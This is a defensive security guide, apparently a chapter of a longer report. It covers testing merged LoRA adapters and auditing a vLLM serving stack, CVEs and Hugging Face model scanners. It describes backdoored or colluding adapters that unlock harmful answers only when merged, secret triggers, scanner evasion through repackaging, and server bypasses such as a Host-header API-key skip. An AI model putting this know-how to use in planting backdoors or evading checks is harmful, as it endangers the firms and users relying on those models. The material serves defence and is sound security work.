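The differences were mostly small. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so about 30 to 260 answers changed, and many of the changes cancelled out in the overall rates. But for adapters trained with one of the methods, merging consistently undid part of the training. On the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, merging raised the rate at which the model followed unfamiliar misleading hints by about six percentage points.

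Rounding is the likely cause. The team merged in bf16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing only two or three significant digits. Just above 1.0, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.0 again. Merging an adapter's small changes into much larger weights can therefore erase the smallest ones. The software can store these changes accurately if it keeps the adapter separate and applies them to the data as it passes through.

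The result from Gupta and colleagues is a good reason not to treat approval of an unmerged adapter as approval of its merged version. Rounding could weaken an adapter that teaches a model to be more careful, and a test of the unmerged adapter would not show this. However, Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmful requests, and none of their adapters was malicious.

### A test procedure

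The engineer should first check whether the two adapters are ever applied to the same answer. If the server applies only one adapter to each request, testing each adapter with the base model is enough. The firm wants to use both at once for German help-desk answers, so it needs the full procedure.

1. Check that both adapters name the firm's base model in adapter_config.json, and that neither has a weight change close to zero. Read both model cards for advice about which other adapters to use. Promptfoo recommends testing such recommended pairs first, because an attacker can use a model card to bring two parts together.
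2. Write down the recipe: the commit of each part, the merging method, the weight given to each adapter and the number format. Add it to the inventory.
3. Build the model exactly as the server will run it. If the server will use merged weights, test merged weights. If it will compress them to eight or four bits, compress them first. Load the result in the serving machine's version of vLLM, in a container without network access.
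4. Confirm that the merge did what the recipe describes. Subtract the base weights from the merged weights and compare the difference with the intended sum of products. Small rounding differences are normal, but large ones suggest that the software added factors or used the wrong scale.
5. Prepare the test requests. Include harmful requests that the model should refuse, harmless ones that resemble them and ordinary customer questions. Translate all of them into German, since the German adapter may affect refusals in that language more than in English. Add some requests that have never been public, because an attacker can test against AdvBench too.
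6. Decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, as Gupta and colleagues did.
7. Send every request to four versions of the model: the base model, the base with the help-desk adapter, the base with the German adapter, and the base with both. Make each version always choose the most likely next piece of text, so that chance does not add differences.
8. Compare the answers request by request as well as in total. Look first at requests that all three of the other versions refused and the combined version answered. Have a person read those answers, since keyword counts can mistake a polite introduction for compliance or miss a refusal in German.
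9. Keep the final model's hash with the results. Repeat the test after any change to a part, a weight, the method or the number format.

The comparison in step 7 separates two kinds of failure. If one adapter alone makes the model answer harmful requests, the firm can reject that adapter. If only the combination does, the firm can still use either adapter alone while it looks for a replacement. Including the base model also keeps the engineer from blaming an adapter for a weakness the base model already had, as the Mistral originals did in the TrojanMerge study.

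With AdvBench's 520 requests, four versions and two languages, the harmful part of the test produces 4,160 responses. If the combined version answers none of the 520 English requests, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the true rate at which it answers such requests is below 0.6%, using the common approximation of three divided by the number of trials. This estimate applies to requests like those in the test but doesn't cover a secret trigger, so a merge containing SMOKE could pass every step. For that risk, checking where the parts came from and monitoring the running server matter more than sending further test requests.

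### How many combinations there are

A firm that serves one fixed pair of adapters needs to test one combination, but a site that hosts adapters, or a firm that lets its users choose them, has many more to test. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n adapters, so 100 adapters make 4,950 pairs. They also make 161,700 groups of three. Each merging method and set of weights adds further tests, so checking every pair with four methods and three sets of weights would take 59,400 tests. *Colluding LoRA* describes exhaustive checking of combinations as computationally intractable, which is right for a collection the size of the Hugging Face Hub.

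For a smaller collection, the firm can screen pairs quickly, because the effects in these experiments were large enough to show up in a few requests. At 71.9%, the lowest TrojanMerge rate in the table, twenty harmful requests would draw about fourteen harmful answers. Screening 4,950 pairs with twenty requests each takes 99,000 answers, which a server can produce in a reasonable time, but screening groups of three the same way takes more than three million. Quick screening would miss weaker effects and anything that needs a trigger, so a pair that passes should still go through the full procedure before the firm serves it.

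Offering fewer combinations takes less work than testing them all. If users may choose only from ten approved pairs, the firm has ten full tests to run. When a merge contains many parts, the firm can test the finished merge first and examine its parts only if that test fails. With five adapters, removing each in turn gives five more models to test. If a harmful effect disappears when one adapter is removed, this suggests that the effect depends on that adapter. Testing all ten pairs from the five adapters would not replace testing the merge itself, because a harmful effect may need three adapters.

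### Whether an attacker can get the parts together

All of these findings come from researchers who made the malicious parts and combined them on purpose. A real attacker would have to persuade someone else to combine them, and with so many models on the Hub, a stranger is very unlikely to choose two particular files by accident. LoRango's results support this objection, since adapters from different pairs produced the unrequested change only 0.5% of the time in a test with four matched pairs. TrojanMerge also lost much of its strength when the user gave one model most of the weight.

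But users follow recommendations rather than choosing adapters at random, and an attacker who publishes a style adapter can recommend a second adapter on the same page. The attacker can publish the two from different accounts so that they appear unrelated. Loading other adapters at the same time may not stop the attack, since the LoRango pairs still worked in 87% to 99% of cases with four unrelated adapters present.

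SMOKE weakens the objection more, because its attacker needs only one popular model and can let the user choose which model to merge it with. Both models must come from the same base model, but people normally merge such models anyway. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged models derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. *RogueMerge* (2026) also studies one malicious model merged with benign ones, where the attacker doesn't know the merge settings.

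It is less clear what an attacker would gain. Someone who only wants harmful text can use a model that was never trained to refuse, without waiting for someone else to merge anything. The attack makes more sense when the victim's deployment matters to the attacker, for instance because its answers appear under a company's name or because the model can act on the company's systems. The attacker also has to get the trigger to the model, which is easy with a public chat assistant and harder with an internal tool.

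For the help-desk firm, a pair of adapters designed to cause harm together is therefore a small risk, unless the documentation for one recommends the other. An accidental problem is more likely, such as a wrong base model, an excessive merge weight or a change lost to rounding. Testing the finished combination can reveal both kinds of problem.

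## Checking the serving engine and the libraries beneath it

Testing the finished model shows how it answers, but a customer's request passes through other software first. On a vLLM server, the program uvicorn receives the request from the network, and the web framework Starlette routes it to the right function. vLLM then checks the API key, a password that client programs send with each request. If the request includes pictures or video, other libraries fetch and decode them. PyTorch does the model's arithmetic.

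Most of the vLLM flaws described so far require the operator to load a malicious repository. An attacker can reach most of the flaws below by sending a request, so they matter more for a public chat assistant.

### A memory address in an error message

CVE-2026-22778 combined two flaws. When a client sent vLLM a damaged image, the image library PIL raised an error whose text included a memory address, and vLLM returned that text to the client. The other flaw was in FFmpeg, a video decoder bundled with OpenCV. According to the advisory in Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*, FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 code could write past the end of a block of memory.

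To run code through an overflow like this, an attacker usually needs to know where certain things are in memory. Operating systems hide these locations by randomizing them. According to NVD, the leaked address cut the possible locations from about 4 billion to about eight, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

The flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only on servers with a video model. A default installation doesn't require an API key, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Setting a key did not stop the attack, because one route accepted the request before the server checked the key.

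CVE-2026-22778 does not qualify as a composition vulnerability, because a reviewer of FFmpeg could have found the overflow and a reviewer of vLLM could have seen that it returned raw error messages. But reviewers working separately would probably have underrated the danger. When the leak later reappeared by itself, it received a severity score of only 5.3, which the vulnerability tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists as medium.

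The leak reappeared because the first repair covered only some of the server's routes. In January 2026, vLLM's developers added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages, and called it in four places. Six days later they added routes compatible with Anthropic's API. These routes handled their own errors and returned the raw text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) describes the same omission in code from March and May. Version 0.23.1rc0 fixed the leak. Kai Aizen, who reported the problem, suggested cleaning all outgoing error messages in one place so that new routes would be covered too.

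According to OSV, both code changes that Corgea links as fixes for CVE-2026-22778 are part of this clean-up of error messages. Upgrading vLLM may therefore leave the overflow in an old copy of OpenCV. A firm that serves a video model should check which FFmpeg version its OpenCV package contains, because pip freeze lists OpenCV but not the decoder inside it.

### One web address, two interpretations

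Some models accept an image or video as a web address, and vLLM fetches the file. Unless the operator restricts which hosts vLLM may contact, an outsider could make the server send requests to machines inside the firm's network. In NVD's example, an attacker could use such requests to send false measurements to the management service of llm-d, a system that runs vLLM across many containers, and make the whole system unstable.

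To apply the restriction, vLLM has to extract the host name from the address. In CVE-2026-24779, it used one parsing library to check the address and another to fetch it, and the two handled one punctuation character differently. An address could therefore pass the check for an approved host, and vLLM would then fetch from a different host.

The fix had the same flaw, but with a different pair of libraries. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* explains that the new check used a parser from urllib3. One of vLLM's two loading functions fetches files with aiohttp, which parses addresses with yarl. Because yarl and urllib3 parsed some addresses differently, an attacker could still get past the restriction until version 0.17.0.

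NVD lists the first fix in version 0.14.1, while Averlon lists it in 0.15.1. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because a firm needs 0.17.0 in either case. Averlon also labels the second flaw critical but lists a CVSS score of 5.4, which is in the medium range.

CVE-2026-24779 and CVE-2026-25960 both pass the composition test. Each parser can follow its own rules consistently, and a reviewer of vLLM would see code that checks an address before fetching it. Finding the second flaw required knowing that aiohttp uses yarl and comparing how yarl and urllib3 parse unusual addresses. A safer design parses the address once and builds the outgoing request from the parts that passed the check. A firewall that limits the server's outgoing connections also helps, because it filters by the destination the server actually tries to reach.

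### What PyTorch stopped checking

vLLM can accept prompt embeddings instead of text. These are the numbers a model converts text into before processing it, and the client sends them as a PyTorch file. Versions affected by CVE-2025-62164 opened this file with weights_only=True, checked that it contained a tensor (an array of numbers) of an accepted number type, and converted the tensor to dense form.

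A dense tensor stores every value, while a sparse one stores only the nonzero values and their positions. If a sparse tensor has a declared size of ten but lists a value at position 5,000, converting it to a dense tensor writes that value far outside the memory reserved for the result. This can crash the server and might let an attacker run code.

vLLM's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), attributes the flaw to PyTorch 2.8.0, which it describes as turning off integrity checks for sparse tensors by default. That isn't quite right. The general setting was already off in earlier releases, as the manual page PyTorch's *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants* shows. The 2.8.0 release notes from PyTorch describe a narrower change, listed as a performance improvement: PyTorch would skip validation when it loaded sparse tensors from external storage. Before 2.8.0, then, loading apparently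 included a check whatever the general setting, and a malformed file would have failed before vLLM converted it.

A later advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, dates the disabled default to about PyTorch 2.0. The general setting and the loading step changed at different times, which is why the two advisories appear to contradict each other.

vLLM had been relying on a check that its own code never mentioned. The affected releases are 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. Because 0.11.1 moved to PyTorch 2.9.0, these two were probably built for 2.8. CVE-2025-62164 passes the composition test. A reviewer of PyTorch would have seen a reasonable speed improvement for people who load their own files, and a reviewer of vLLM would have seen a restricted load followed by a check of the type.

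Fixing the flaw took three attempts. Version 0.11.1 only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so operators who turned them on were still exposed, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing validation. MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), published on 13 August, recorded a way to bypass that validation as CVE-2026-73557.

This bypass was possible because PyTorch's switch for the checks applies to the whole process. vLLM turned the switch on, loaded a tensor and then restored the previous setting. But the server can load tensors for several parts of a request at once. If one load finished before another, it could turn the switch off and leave the second tensor unchecked.

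The bypass affects vLLM versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, if the operator has enabled prompt embeddings. Its score is 6.3, against 8.8 for the original flaw, and MITRE records only a limited effect on the server's availability. CVE-2026-73557 also passes the test, because vLLM turned on the checks using the method PyTorch provides, and the fault appeared only when vLLM did so in several threads at once.

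vLLM now puts a lock around the switch, so that only one load can use it at a time. The same code limits how much memory a tensor may take up, because even a valid sparse tensor can overload a server: a file of 2.6 kilobytes can expand to 3.4 gigabytes. vLLM's audio route had a similar problem. It limited the size of the compressed upload but not of the decoded sound, so a 25-megabyte file could expand to about 14.9 gigabytes, according to NixOS.

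### Checks that disappear in optimised mode

A Python assert statement stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers normally use it to catch their own mistakes during development. Python skips every assert statement when an operator starts it in optimised mode, using either the -O option or the PYTHONOPTIMIZE environment variable.

vLLM used an assert as a security check when it loaded a model's activation function, a simple function that a network applies within its layers. In normal mode, the check stopped a malicious model from supplying something else. In optimised mode the check was gone, and the model could run code on the server. This flaw is CVE-2026-41523, which version 0.22.0 fixed.

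An attacker can exploit the vulnerability by publishing a malicious model, but only if someone loads that model on a server in optimised mode. NVD's phrase "any unauthenticated attacker" therefore makes the attack sound easier than it is. The score of 7.5 in NixOS reflects both conditions, rating the attack as complex and dependent on a user's action.

CVE-2026-41523 fails the composition test because the misuse of assert is visible in vLLM's source. Ordinary testing would still miss it, since the assert check works whenever Python runs in normal mode.

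An assert can also cause harm when it runs. vLLM's developers had added one only to help mypy, which checks code for type errors before it runs. The assert required every request to contain text, but vLLM also allowed requests with only prompt embeddings. On some models, such a request made the assert fail and could put the server out of service. Version 0.24.0 fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2026-55514, by replacing the assert with code that handles both kinds of request, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514*.

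### An API key that the server did not ask for

Every web request has a path, which identifies the function the client wants, and a Host header, which names the site. vLLM required the API key only for paths that began with /v1. It took the path from a full address that Starlette built from the Host header and the original path.

Starlette did not check whether the header was a valid host name, so a client could send a malformed header that changed where the path seemed to begin in the full address. vLLM then checked a path that needed no key, but Starlette used the original path to choose the function and passed the request to a protected one. CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) reproduces the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-48746), which covers vLLM from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.

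Either project could fix the vulnerability. vLLM 0.22.0 reads the path that Starlette uses to choose the function, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-48746*. Starlette 1.0.1 validates the Host header, which also protects other programs built on Starlette. According to the timeline in *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette*, the security firm X41 D-Sec found the problem on 27 January 2026 and contacted Starlette's maintainer on 4 February, but the patch became public only on 21 May.

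*BADHOST* (2026), by OSTIF, a non-profit that organises security audits of open-source software, calls the case a "responsibility gap". If Starlette's maintainer had not acted, thousands of exposed projects would each have needed their own fix.

OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026), the advisory for Starlette, scores the flaw 6.5, while the vLLM advisory scores it 9.1. InfoQ (2026) reports the researchers' objection that 6.5 "understates the downstream impact". Both scores are defensible because they describe different products. Starlette does not use the reconstructed path to make security decisions, and X41 D-Sec's rating records no harm to Starlette but high harm to the systems that depend on it. A firm that runs vLLM should use the 9.1 score.

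This flaw narrowly passes the composition test. A reviewer of Starlette might have noticed the missing validation but would have seen no harm from it within Starlette. A reviewer of vLLM would have had to question whether the path Starlette supplied was the real one. X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing vLLM, by following its code into Starlette.

A third component can also prevent the attack. Servers behind nginx, a web server that can pass requests on to other programs, are unaffected because nginx rejects invalid Host headers. If someone later removed nginx, an old version of vLLM would become vulnerable again without any change to its files.

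### Several adapters on one running server

A serving engine can keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes doing this within a single batch, a group of requests that the graphics processor handles together. Because each adapter takes up memory, SGLang limits each batch to eight adapters by default.

CVE-2026-10300 let a batch exceed that limit. A partly machine-written account, vuln.today's *SGLang CVE-2026-10300* (2026), suggests that the scheduler miscounted the adapters in use while SGLang was processing a long request in pieces. A new request with a different adapter could then join a batch already at the limit and make an assertion fail. The original GitHub report's title, *SGlang Scheduler LoRA Limit Bypass Causes DoS via Assertion Failure*, supports this explanation.

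The flaw causes a denial of service and has a score of 3.7. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) rates exploitation as difficult and, in August 2026, still listed no fixed version. If the explanation is right, an operator can avoid the flaw by keeping the total number of adapters offered within the batch limit, since no mix of requests could then exceed it. The flaw fails the composition test because the scheduler and the adapter manager are both part of SGLang, but none of the adapters has to be malicious, so checking their files would not have helped.

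In vLLM versions from 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0, the code that unpacks GGUF weights could store a size in a number type too small to hold it. The code then filled only part of the graphics memory it had reserved. On a server shared by several customers, the rest could still hold data from another customer's request, according to NixOS. This flaw scores 5.3. It also fails the test, because the mistake is in vLLM's own code.

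Adapters create another way for customers' requests to mix. Engines save intermediate results and reuse them when two requests begin with the same text. Those results depend on the combined weights W′, so results computed with one adapter are wrong for another. A tester can check for this by sending the same prompts to each adapter separately, then to all of them at once, and comparing the answers. A mix-up is easy to recognise if the adapters behave in obviously different ways, such as answering in different languages.

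Some servers also let clients load new adapters while the server is running. The client then chooses which file the server opens, so checks on adapter files have to cover every file a client could name. A firm with a fixed set of adapters should turn this feature off.

### Questions for a review

1. What does the server return when a request fails? Send harmless invalid requests to every route and look for memory addresses, file paths and package names in the replies. Repeat this after each upgrade, because new routes may handle errors differently.
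2. Does one library check a value that another library interprets again? Look for web addresses, request paths and file sizes. If the code parses a value twice, test both parsers with the same unusual inputs, or change the code to pass on the parsed result.
3. Which checks does the engine leave to a dependency? Read the dependency's release notes for every version that an upgrade skips, including the sections on performance. Keep a few malformed files that the server should reject, and try them again after each upgrade.
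4. Does a safeguard use a setting that the whole process shares? If so, run the rejection tests with many simultaneous requests as well as one at a time.
5. Can a start-up option remove a check? Search for assert statements in code that handles requests or downloaded files. Then check the options and environment variables in the inventory for Python's optimised mode.
6. Which routes does the API key protect? List every route and call each one without a key, both through the proxy and directly from inside the network.
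7. What do different customers share? Include graphics memory, saved intermediate results and the limit on adapters in a batch.
8. Where did the packages in the container come from? Until version 0.22.1, vLLM's instructions for building a container requested a package from an outside index, although nobody had registered its name on PyPI. The build settings let the installer choose between the two sources, so anyone who registered the name could have put code into new containers. NixOS lists a score of 8.8 for this flaw.

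Questions 2 and 3 take the most time because the reviewer has to read code from at least two projects. The work is manageable if the reviewer starts where outside data enters the server and follows only the routes the firm uses.

### The flaws on the example serving machine

The firm's vLLM 0.13.0 is in the range of most of these flaws, but the serving machine's model and settings close several of them.

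| Flaw | Status on vLLM 0.13.0 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | In range, but closed without a video model | Serving a video model |
| CVE-2026-24779 | In range, but probably out of reach with a text model | Serving a model that accepts media addresses |
| CVE-2026-25960 | Bypasses a fix that this version lacks | Upgrading to a version with only the first fix |
| CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2026-56340 | Fixed | None |
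| CVE-2026-73557 | Outside the affected range | Upgrading to 0.20.2rc0 or later, but below 0.26.0, and enabling prompt embeddings |
| CVE-2026-41523 | In range; open only in optimised mode | Setting PYTHONOPTIMIZE or using -O |
| CVE-2026-48746 | Open unless a proxy such as nginx rejects bad headers | Removing the proxy |
| GGUF memory flaw | In range, but closed with safetensors weights | Switching to a GGUF copy of the model |
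| CVE-2026-10300 | SGLang absent | Replacing vLLM with SGLang |

The API-key bypass is the most urgent because it needs no special model or setting. If customers' requests reach vLLM directly, the engineer should put nginx in front of it the same day. The proxy should also block every route the chat assistant does not use, because vLLM requires a key only on paths that begin with /v1. Installing Starlette 1.0.1 by itself might also work, but it may not be compatible with vLLM 0.13.0, so the engineer would have to test it in a separate environment first.

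The engineer should also send the server a request containing the URL of an image on a test machine the firm controls. vLLM should refuse the request because the model handles only text, and the test machine's log will show whether vLLM tried to fetch the image before refusing.

For the permanent repair, vLLM 0.26.0 or later is a better target than 0.18.0 or 0.22.0 because it includes the fixes for all the vLLM flaws in this table. Version 0.18.0 leaves the API-key bypass open. Version 0.22.0 closes it but can still leak memory addresses and has the concurrency flaw in prompt embeddings. The engineer should test the upgrade with both adapters while nginx protects the old server.

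## What the Hub's scanner flags tell a user

Most of the checks described so far take hours or days, but the Hub shows scan results beside a file before anyone downloads it. Hugging Face was the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The results can keep an engineer from opening a malicious file, but they cover one file or repository at a time.

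### The scanners and what they look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit triggers a scan with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. In July 2026, Hugging Face also listed a scan of pickle files, a scan for secrets such as passwords, and two scanners from outside firms, Protect AI and JFrog. The malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results also appear on the Hub.

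| Scanner | What it examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file | Malware |
| Pickle import scan | Pickle files | Functions and modules on a list of suspicious names |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories | Exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog | Model files | Harmful uses of code stored with the weights |
| VirusTotal | Files, including models and datasets | Threats, with a link to a public report |

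The pickle import scan reads a file's instructions without running them and lists what the file would import. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", because the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. It also says that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. That is probably out of date, since Cisco has announced an updated ClamAV engine for the Hub with detection designed for AI files.

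An import list shows which functions a file can call but not whether the calls are harmful, so JFrog's scanner also analyses the code it finds. JFrog says in its product announcement that this eliminates 96% of the false alarms from the Hub's other scanners.

### A warning without a block

On the page for *unsafe-model*, a small Hugging Face test repository, a user sees a line at the top stating that the model has one file scanned as unsafe. The Hub still lists the file and shows beside it the import it detected, Python's exec function, which runs text as a program.

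Hugging Face's documentation says that the Hub warns users about a flagged file and advises the owner to remove it, but does not describe any block on downloads. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls the warning a little tag and argues that people who download a model have little or no protection. Users who load the model by name in a program may not see the tag, because the program never displays the model's page. A firm that wants to block downloads has to add its own policy, such as the example in Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, which refuses any model the Hub's scan has not marked safe.

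A file with no badge has not necessarily been found safe, because its scan may be pending or may have failed. Each result also applies only to a particular commit. Protect AI publishes its results in Insights DB, which by April 2025 covered more than four million model versions in about 1.4 million repositories, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. The database's record for the test repository, *hf-internal-testing / unsafe-model*, marks the newest of four commits as unsafe and the other three as never scanned. Two of those three already contained the dangerous file, so an engineer who pinned one of them would find no warning for that commit.

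Disabling a repository is a separate step, and it does not remove copies on other sites. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models. Two days later all five repositories were disabled, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found one of the files, with a matching hash, still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The page there showed 173 downloads.

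### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them, using 16,977 flagged models from Insights DB as of January 2026. The flags covered three kinds of threat: code that runs when a file is opened, unsafe operations that run when the model is used, and backdoors built into the network's structure. The team then searched for the models' names in four places.

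| Place searched | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 code locations in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuning records on the Hub | 136 (0.8%) had derivatives | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Applications hosted on the Hub | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

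The study's main example is a sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, with more than 655,000 downloads. Insights DB flags its pickle file for code execution. The classifier's name appears 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories, five of which publish container images that include the model. It also appears in 82 applications on the Hub and has 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four of the derivatives had moved to safetensors, and scanners had not examined most of the 24. Someone who checks only a derivative's page could miss a warning about its parent.

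These counts measure mentions, and a program may mention a model without loading it. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The search also misses names that a program assembles while running, so the counts can be too high or too low.

### How developers load them

To see how programs use flagged models, the researchers narrowed the code to 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder and converted each file into a graph of its function calls, data flow and branches. After removing the parts unconnected to the placeholder, they used an algorithm to find the most frequent structures around it in each framework.

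This produced 809 patterns, which fell to 195 once the team removed those contained in larger ones. Nearly all the usage took one of four forms:

- The program passes the model's name straight to a loading function.
- It stores the name in a variable first. In the PEFT example, a script stores the names of a base model and an adapter, then loads one after the other.
- It passes the name through a function that the developers wrote themselves.
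- It loads the model only under some condition, such as when no saved copy exists.

None of the patterns checked the model's origin or sanitised the file. Their conditions only controlled which model to load or when.

However, the method could have missed some precautions. An algorithm that looks for frequent structures misses a check that only a few careful projects make. The team also removed most text values from the graphs, so a commit identifier passed as text would probably not appear in them. The finding is good evidence that checks are uncommon in this code, but it doesn't prove that nobody pins versions.

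In a further analysis, Nguyen and colleagues found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model by a relevant route, and judged 553 of them unsafe. Of these, 533 involved code that runs when a file is opened. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of those cases, and the developer had omitted or disabled the safeguard in the other 261. The figure of 261 depends on the installed versions, because the researchers counted every `torch.load` call without `weights_only` as unsafe, even though PyTorch 2.6 changed the default to `True`.

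### How many flags are false alarms

The study did not run the flagged models, so it can't show how many would do harm. The paper acknowledges that its results depend on labels that a scanner generated automatically. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of 1.4 million repositories, about 14,000 harmless ones would be flagged.

Ali and Case (2026) measured false alarms more directly in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran four scanners on 10,000 recently uploaded models and found 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Manual inspection confirmed eight of the 565 as malicious, about one in 71. The other 557 made harmless use of a function on a scanner's list of suspicious names.

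That ratio probably makes the Hub's flags look worse than they are, because it combines the mistakes of all four scanners. In a separate test on 252 harmless files, PickleScan, which the Hub's pickle scan uses, flagged 16. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, also flagged 16. ModelAudit flagged 91, partly because it misclassified ordinary weights as an attempt to exploit CVE-2026-24747, and Fickling flagged all 252. It is still unknown how many of Insights DB's 16,977 flags are false, so "flagged" is a safer description of those models than "malicious".

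Owners of wrongly flagged models can object informally. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the security centre CIRCL asked how to appeal a warning on a model that rates the severity of vulnerabilities, and the respondent suggested emailing Hugging Face.

### Malicious files that scanners miss

Ali and Case also built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model in isolation and records the system calls it makes. Among 145,000 models from three sharing sites, it found 41 malicious ones, all on the Hub. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. One of the 41 gave an outsider remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had been on the Hub for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

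The comparison favours ModelShield because its own discoveries made up the sample. The other scanners had found eight malicious models among the 10,000, and ModelShield detected only five of them. It is sensible to use both kinds of scanner, since ModelShield can report only what happens during a test run, whereas the others can find harmful code that never runs.

Files evade scanners in two main ways. Some call an unlisted function that has the same effect as one on the suspicious list. Others use a form of packaging that the library can open but the scanner can't. When Ali and Case tested ten published variations in how a file is packaged or encoded, ModelScan caught two, PickleScan three and ModelAudit five. A longer list of suspicious functions helps only against the first method, and it raises more false alarms.

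The models Düzgün found were in GGUF, a format that does not use pickle, so a scan of pickle imports has nothing to examine in them. Two of them contained a Windows trojan, stored after the weights, where it could do nothing by itself. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text that a program wraps around each prompt, so that the model printed a command for unpacking the trojan.

### Scanning configuration files

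Configuration files are harder to scan because the same entry can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) used simple rules to look for three risks in these files across 150,000 repositories on the Hub. The rules marked 13,091 repositories for entries that read or write files, 1,324 for entries that contact websites, and 35,761 for entries that refer to other repositories.

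Most of the marked repositories were probably harmless. The researchers examined 1,000 of them with ConfigScan, a tool that gives a language model the configuration file, a summary of the repository's instructions and information about the libraries involved. ConfigScan classified two as malicious and cleared the other 998, and a manual check gave the same results. The evidence against the two is thin, since the paper reports only that their configuration files refer to unknown repositories. Because the sample included only marked repositories, the test doesn't measure how many malicious files the rules missed.

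The rules would probably have missed the configuration file in CVE-2026-4372. They look mainly for words such as "file" and "url", for web addresses and file paths, and for one field that normally holds the model's own name. An attention setting with a value of the form `owner/repository` matches none of these. ConfigScan's second stage might have done better because it considers the library's code, but only if it examined the right version of transformers and accounted for what the kernels package does with a repository's name.

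### What a file scan leaves out

Even a perfect scan of the model's repository would miss CVE-2026-4372, because the harmful code was in a second repository. Scanning the second repository separately would help only if someone knew the two were connected, and its owner could keep it harmless until the scan was over. A file scanner also doesn't test how a model answers, so it would miss adapters that cause harm only when combined.

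Running the model also tests the libraries it uses, but only those installed on the test machine. ModelShield at first missed five malicious files because its environment lacked packages they needed, but it detected all five after Ali and Case installed those packages. By the same reasoning, it could catch an attack through CVE-2026-4372 only in an environment with the vulnerable combination of packages. A firm that runs such a test should therefore build the test environment from its own inventory.

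### Acting on a result

A flag on any file the help-desk firm plans to use is a reason to stop. Most flags may be false alarms, but looking into one takes far less time than recovering a machine after an attack. The engineer should not open the file, and should note which scanner flagged it and which import the scanner reported. The engineer should reject any pickle-based adapter that imports anything outside PyTorch's approved list. A flag on the base model's page also matters when the firm uses a fine-tuned derivative, even if the derivative has none.

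If a file has no flag, the engineer should confirm that the scanners finished and that their results apply to the pinned commit. A clean result is modest evidence that the file contains no known kind of malicious code. It is almost no evidence of how the file will behave with a particular library version or another adapter, so the engineer still has to trace the configuration and test the combined model. The inventory should record the result with its date and commit, because a scanner may flag the same file later.

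## Looking up a stack in the vulnerability databases

The Hub's scans cover only uploaded files, so the engineer has to search the vulnerability databases for flaws in installed libraries, using the inventory as the list of search terms. The search takes minutes, but deciding whether each result applies takes much longer because the databases match one package at a time. Conditions that involve a second package appear only in the written description, if at all.

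### The procedure

1. Query OSV for every package in the inventory, giving the registry (PyPI), the exact name and the exact version. Google's OSV-Scanner can do this for a whole environment. Use the name that pip freeze prints, such as "torch" rather than "pytorch".
2. Search the CVE list and the project's GitHub advisories by project name. Some OSV entries refer only to a Git repository, and a package query misses them.
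3. Group the results using OSV's aliases. One flaw may have a CVE number, a GHSA number and a PYSEC number, which comes from the Python community's own advisory database.
4. Read the maintainers' advisory, then the CVE record, then the finder's account if there is one. Write down every condition they mention, including other packages, settings, file types and anything the victim has to do.
5. Compare these conditions with the inventory of each machine.
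6. If the sources disagree about versions, look in the installed package for the code they describe. Corgea recommends this for the PEFT flaw, as "a code question, not just a package-version question".
7. Record whether an attacker can reach the flaw on that machine, with the reason and the date.

The engineer should repeat the search whenever the inventory changes, and regularly in between, because new records can cover old versions.

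### Results for the example stack

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to nine flaws, three of which appear once for each machine. The results apply if the firm has converted the German adapter to safetensors but has not yet upgraded either machine.

| Installed package | Flaw | Entry that matches the version | What else an attack needs | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: transformers 4.57.6 | CVE-2026-4372 | CVE record | kernels (installed) and a malicious config.json | Yes |
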